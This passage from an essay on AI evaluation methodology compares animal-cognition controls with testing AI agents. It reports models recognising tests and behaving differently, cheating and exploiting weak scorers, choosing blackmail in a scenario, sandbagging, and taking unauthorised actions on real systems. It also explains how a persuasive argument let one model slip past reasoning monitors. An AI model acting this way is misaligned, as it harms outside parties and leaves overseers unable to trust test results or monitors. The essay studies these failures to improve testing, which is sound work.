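Farrar and Ostojić (2019), in *The illusion of science in comparative cognition*, doubt that this debate has made research on animal minds more reliable. They describe a small field with ambiguous definitions, a bias towards exceptional abilities and probably many false positives. The field also has no formal method for showing that an animal lacks an ability. The bias has persisted although critics have proposed other explanations for decades. Farrar and Ostojić think that the constant criticism can even impede progress by creating an illusion of rigour.

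Tests of AI agents could have the same problem. A report that lists five controls looks scientific even if nobody has checked that any of them detects what it should.

Boyle (2021) argues in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition* that we should expect frequent criticism in a field with so little settled theory. An experiment on whether chimpanzees have a particular kind of memory also tests assumptions about what that memory is, how it develops and how to measure it. When the result is surprising, any of these assumptions may be wrong.

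Boyle also doubts that repeating experiments will settle much. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, explain that direct replications, which follow the original methods as closely as possible, provide information about a finding's reliability and validity. But suppose a second group of chimpanzees fails a test that the first group passed. The first result may have been a fluke, or the groups may differ because the ability depends on upbringing, in which case the second experiment was not a direct replication.

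Even in physics, a repeated result may not be decisive. In 2011 an experiment at CERN seemed to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light, and a direct replication produced the same result. Physicists trusted the theory of relativity more than the experiment, so they looked for a mistake and found one. Similarly, psychologists who failed fifteen times to reproduce a well-known effect in learning still believed in it. Comparative cognition rarely has a theory that strong to rely on, so Boyle expects its experiments to adjust several competing theories gradually and seldom to refute one outright.

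This explains why the criticism is so common, but it doesn't show whether the criticism does any good, which was Farrar and Ostojić's complaint. Testers of agents are better placed to find out. They can run the same model on the same tasks dozens of times, so they can learn with fairly little effort whether a score gap is real. They can't learn its cause from repetition, but they can also test the controls on agents whose methods they know, as Atinafu and Cohen did when they used a scripted attacker to test their tampering detectors.

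Testers could do the same for recall by training a small model on the answers to half of a set of new tasks and then disguising all the tasks. The disguise should lower the score much more on the half whose answers the model was trained on. If the scores on both halves fall equally, the disguise has only made the tasks harder. If neither score falls, the model may still be matching the disguised tasks to the answers it learned. Either way, the testers would know not to rely on that disguise as a control for recall.

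## Why agents are harder subjects than animals

Pfungst could assume that Hans did not know he was in an experiment and could not take off his blinders. Few cues could reach the horse, so Pfungst could test them one at a time. Thorndike knew which boxes each of his cats had already learned to open. Experimenters designed their controls for subjects like these, and an AI agent can differ from them on each point.

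### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best overall score was 0.83 and the best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

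Li and colleagues ran a similar study with 12 models and a largely new set of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. The measurements were easy to bias. Every judge model rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those with other models, so tests will look easier to spot in a collection with many of these sessions.

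The wording of the question mattered too. GPT-5.4 labelled at least 89% of the SWE-bench transcripts as tests when asked about their origin, but at most 5% when asked about the motivation behind them. Both answers are defensible because the testers used real bugs that somebody once needed to fix.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, looked for unprompted suspicion in the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. Suspicion appeared in 19% of the episodes where the model gave a single reply and in 6% of those where it steered the robot step by step.

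Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with its new models, suggest that recognition of tests is becoming more common. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and judged that recognition of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema also complains that the system card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

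Other companies' models show the same trend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes it in OpenAI's models. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

An agent can also infer from its surroundings that someone has already solved its task. Jain describes an agent that had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that a fix already existed and searched for it instead of working one out. Testers who check only whether an environment contains the answer could easily miss such a clue, because the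 installed program mainly showed that an answer existed.

### What recognition changes

In the jq case, recognition led the agent towards a shortcut, but it seems to have the opposite effect on Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), ran the model in an environment with a planted shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

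The added line revealed the test, but it also indicated that the model's behaviour was under observation, which a model could take as a request to behave well. Testers could compare it with a line that describes the test as a benchmark of speed. If cheating fell just as much with that line, the drop more likely came from recognising the test alone.

The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a problem for tests that rely on bait. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of a larger set of baited environments, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task. In peralice's view, it probably exploits weak scorers about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore owe part of the low cheating rates reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) to recognizing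 bait.

Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the more obvious hazards may have both aroused suspicion and been easier to avoid. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse to pour something, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured it. *SayDo* finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

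*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. But behaviour does change when researchers artificially strengthen or weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the change vary between models. Testers therefore have to measure the effect for each model because they can't apply a standard correction.

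### An undisclosed training history

Animal researchers often need to know a subject's history to interpret its behaviour. Cat 12's experience with other boxes might explain some of its rapid progress in box A. Researchers could check the Twycross apes for a learned habit because they knew what the apes had been rewarded for in an earlier experiment. Developers of leading AI models disclose little about their training data, so outside testers often can't tell whether an agent has met a task before.

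The training data may also include descriptions of the controls. Researchers publish how they plant bait, and a later model could learn from these accounts what bait looks like, just as it could learn published variants of old tasks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn in training about tests may make them act more safely, even if they never mention a test.

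Training text can affect a test in ways that its designers are unlikely to think of checking. Claude chose blackmail in a fictional scenario, and Anthropic now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

Even a trainer with full records may not know what the subject has learned. Von Osten knew he had taught Hans with counting frames, but didn't realize he had also taught the horse to watch people's heads. In 2026 Anthropic searched its training data and records for the origin of biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, which tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. The company could not identify a single root cause.

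Researchers can get closer to Thorndike's position with models whose developers publish copies from several stages of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau compared such copies of Olmo 3 in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). An AI judge found at least a weak sign of test recognition in 0.9% of the larger model's outputs before the model had learned to answer users, 3.4% after training on example answers, and 6.1% after training in reasoning. But Olmo is much smaller than the leading models, and its training history is no substitute for theirs.

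### Controls that age

A control that works on one crow will probably work on crows caught twenty years later, but developers replace AI models within months, and a control that works for one model may fail for the next. In Jain's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the harness barely lowered Opus 4.6's score, and testers who had tried only that model might have decided they didn't need the seal. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 lost 4.3 points and Opus 4.8 lost about twice as many. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4, so not every new generation depends more on leaks.

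An agent may also find a shortcut that the testers have not listed. For *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, audited every trace, and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. In earlier audits, the rate was 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 3.4% of successful runs in another study. The audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so newer models' resourcefulness is only one possible reason for the difference.

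Kouremetis then added instructions against cheating. Under the strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the instructions increased cheating in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards the test's infrastructure. Testers who monitored only web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

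Detectors can become outdated in the same way. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the record of a serious incident involving Mythos 5, those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed it. The model had written an argument that its environment was simulated, and these monitors treated the argument as sound. A monitor that passed its checks on one model's traces may therefore need rechecking on a model whose reasoning is more persuasive.

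Published findings also become outdated quickly. Only four days before writing about Fable 5.2, peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested.

### Leaks in the apparatus

Thorndike would have noticed a cat leaving its box through a loose board, but testers may not notice for months when an agent does something equivalent. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions or taken other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, notified the agencies, and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

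Earlier tests had more serious consequences. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline.

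One of those four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained the incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Apart from the harm to outsiders, an unnoticed connection makes a score misleading because testers will record the run as sealed.

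Closing the network for all tests prevents much of this. Where a task needs websites, simulated ones can replace the real ones, but they may make the test easier to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI warns that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test to the model. In the supposedly offline tests, some models treated real systems as part of a simulation, or at least wrote that they did.

### Copying and resetting the subject

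Once Tony had chased a ball thrown against the second wall, Morgan could never again test how the dog would behave without that experience. An agent's underlying model normally does not change while it works, so testers can restore the files and the record of the run to an earlier point, change one thing, and start again as often as their budget allows.

Anthropic used this method to investigate the incidents, restarting runs from chosen points and editing the evidence the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

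A third model had stopped in the original run as soon as it identified its target as real. It continued on most of the reruns, so its good behaviour the first time may have been luck. A researcher who had seen an animal stop once, under conditions that could not be repeated, could not have discovered this.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, so outside checks are important. It has given the research organisation METR wide access for an independent investigation. Another problem is that models can still recognise a rerun as a simulation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models acted harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

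Testers could use restarts to find out whether an agent needed a shortcut it took, which a trace alone seldom shows. Suppose an agent is about to open a page with the published fix. Testers could restart the run from that moment 20 times with the page available and 20 times with an error message in its place. They would have to block other copies of the fix in both conditions. If the agent passed 18 times with the page and 15 times without it, it could mostly have managed alone. If it passed 18 times with the page but only twice without it, it depended on the page, at least from that point in the run.

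### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, known as its activations. Heidari and colleagues used them to look for test recognition in six openly available models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. With *a*ᵢ for the activations that prompt pair *i* produces at a chosen layer of the model, the average difference

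*v* = (1/16) Σ (*a*ᵢ(user) − *a*ᵢ(evaluator))

gives a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. The position of a new prompt along this direction is its score, and a low score means that the model's activity resembles its activity in a test.

At each model's best layer, this score distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. A random direction did worse, so the result is not just a general property of the activations. But benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in style as well as in purpose, and the score may partly reflect that. If we paired benchmark questions with user messages at random, an AUROC of 0.7 would also mean that the score ranked three pairs in ten in the wrong order, which is too unreliable to decide whether a particular run was affected.

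The internal scores correlated only weakly with signs of test recognition in what the models wrote. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than for a random direction. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of recognition. But when Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction of a test, models mentioned tests more often. The direction therefore has some connection with recognition, even though it can't be used to predict which outputs will mention it.

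A better check uses a model whose behaviour is known. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its activations. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes the result and notes that the method requires access to the model's internals. Outside testers generally don't have that access for the leading commercial models.

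There is less evidence that internal activity can reveal reward hacking. Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated* describes a signal in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled "desperation" by researchers, that rose under pressure and made cheating more likely. Testers would need to know how often the signal rises in honest runs before using it as a detector, since an agent may be under pressure and still do the work properly.

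Such methods are becoming more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

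### Which controls still work

If an agent repairs a new bug in a sealed harness, that is evidence of ability even if it knew it was being tested, because recognising a test does not show it how to repair the bug. A failure is more ambiguous, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The score gap between open and sealed runs is fairly safe to interpret as long as the agent recognises both as tests equally often. Testers could check this by showing the model transcripts from both kinds of run, with the obvious signs of the seal removed, and asking Li and colleagues' questions about each.

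Tests of how often an agent takes shortcuts are much more vulnerable. If *a* is the rate when the agent thinks the work is real, *b* the rate when it recognises a test, and *r* the share of tests it recognises, the testers will measure

*M* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *r**b*

Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 40% of real jobs but only 5% of tests it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 8.5%, about a fifth of the true rate. If a more realistic version of the tests lowers recognition to 50%, the measured rate rises to 22.5%. Testers could use these two results to estimate the rate with no recognition, which in this example would give the correct 40%.

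The estimate would be rougher with real agents. Testers would have to know how often the agent recognised each version as a test without being asked, and the more realistic version would have to be equally tempting in other respects. If the agent recognised every version, they would learn nothing about how it behaves in real work. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. To learn how such an agent behaves in real work, testers may have to study records of real use, where they can't choose the tasks or plant a cue so easily.

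The other problems mostly make testing more expensive. Testers can write new tasks when they don't know a model's history, rerun their controls for each new model, and search old transcripts for leaks. Anthropic's wider search began with an automatic scan for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million transcripts for an AI model to review. Few outside testers could afford such a search, and they would not have the transcripts.
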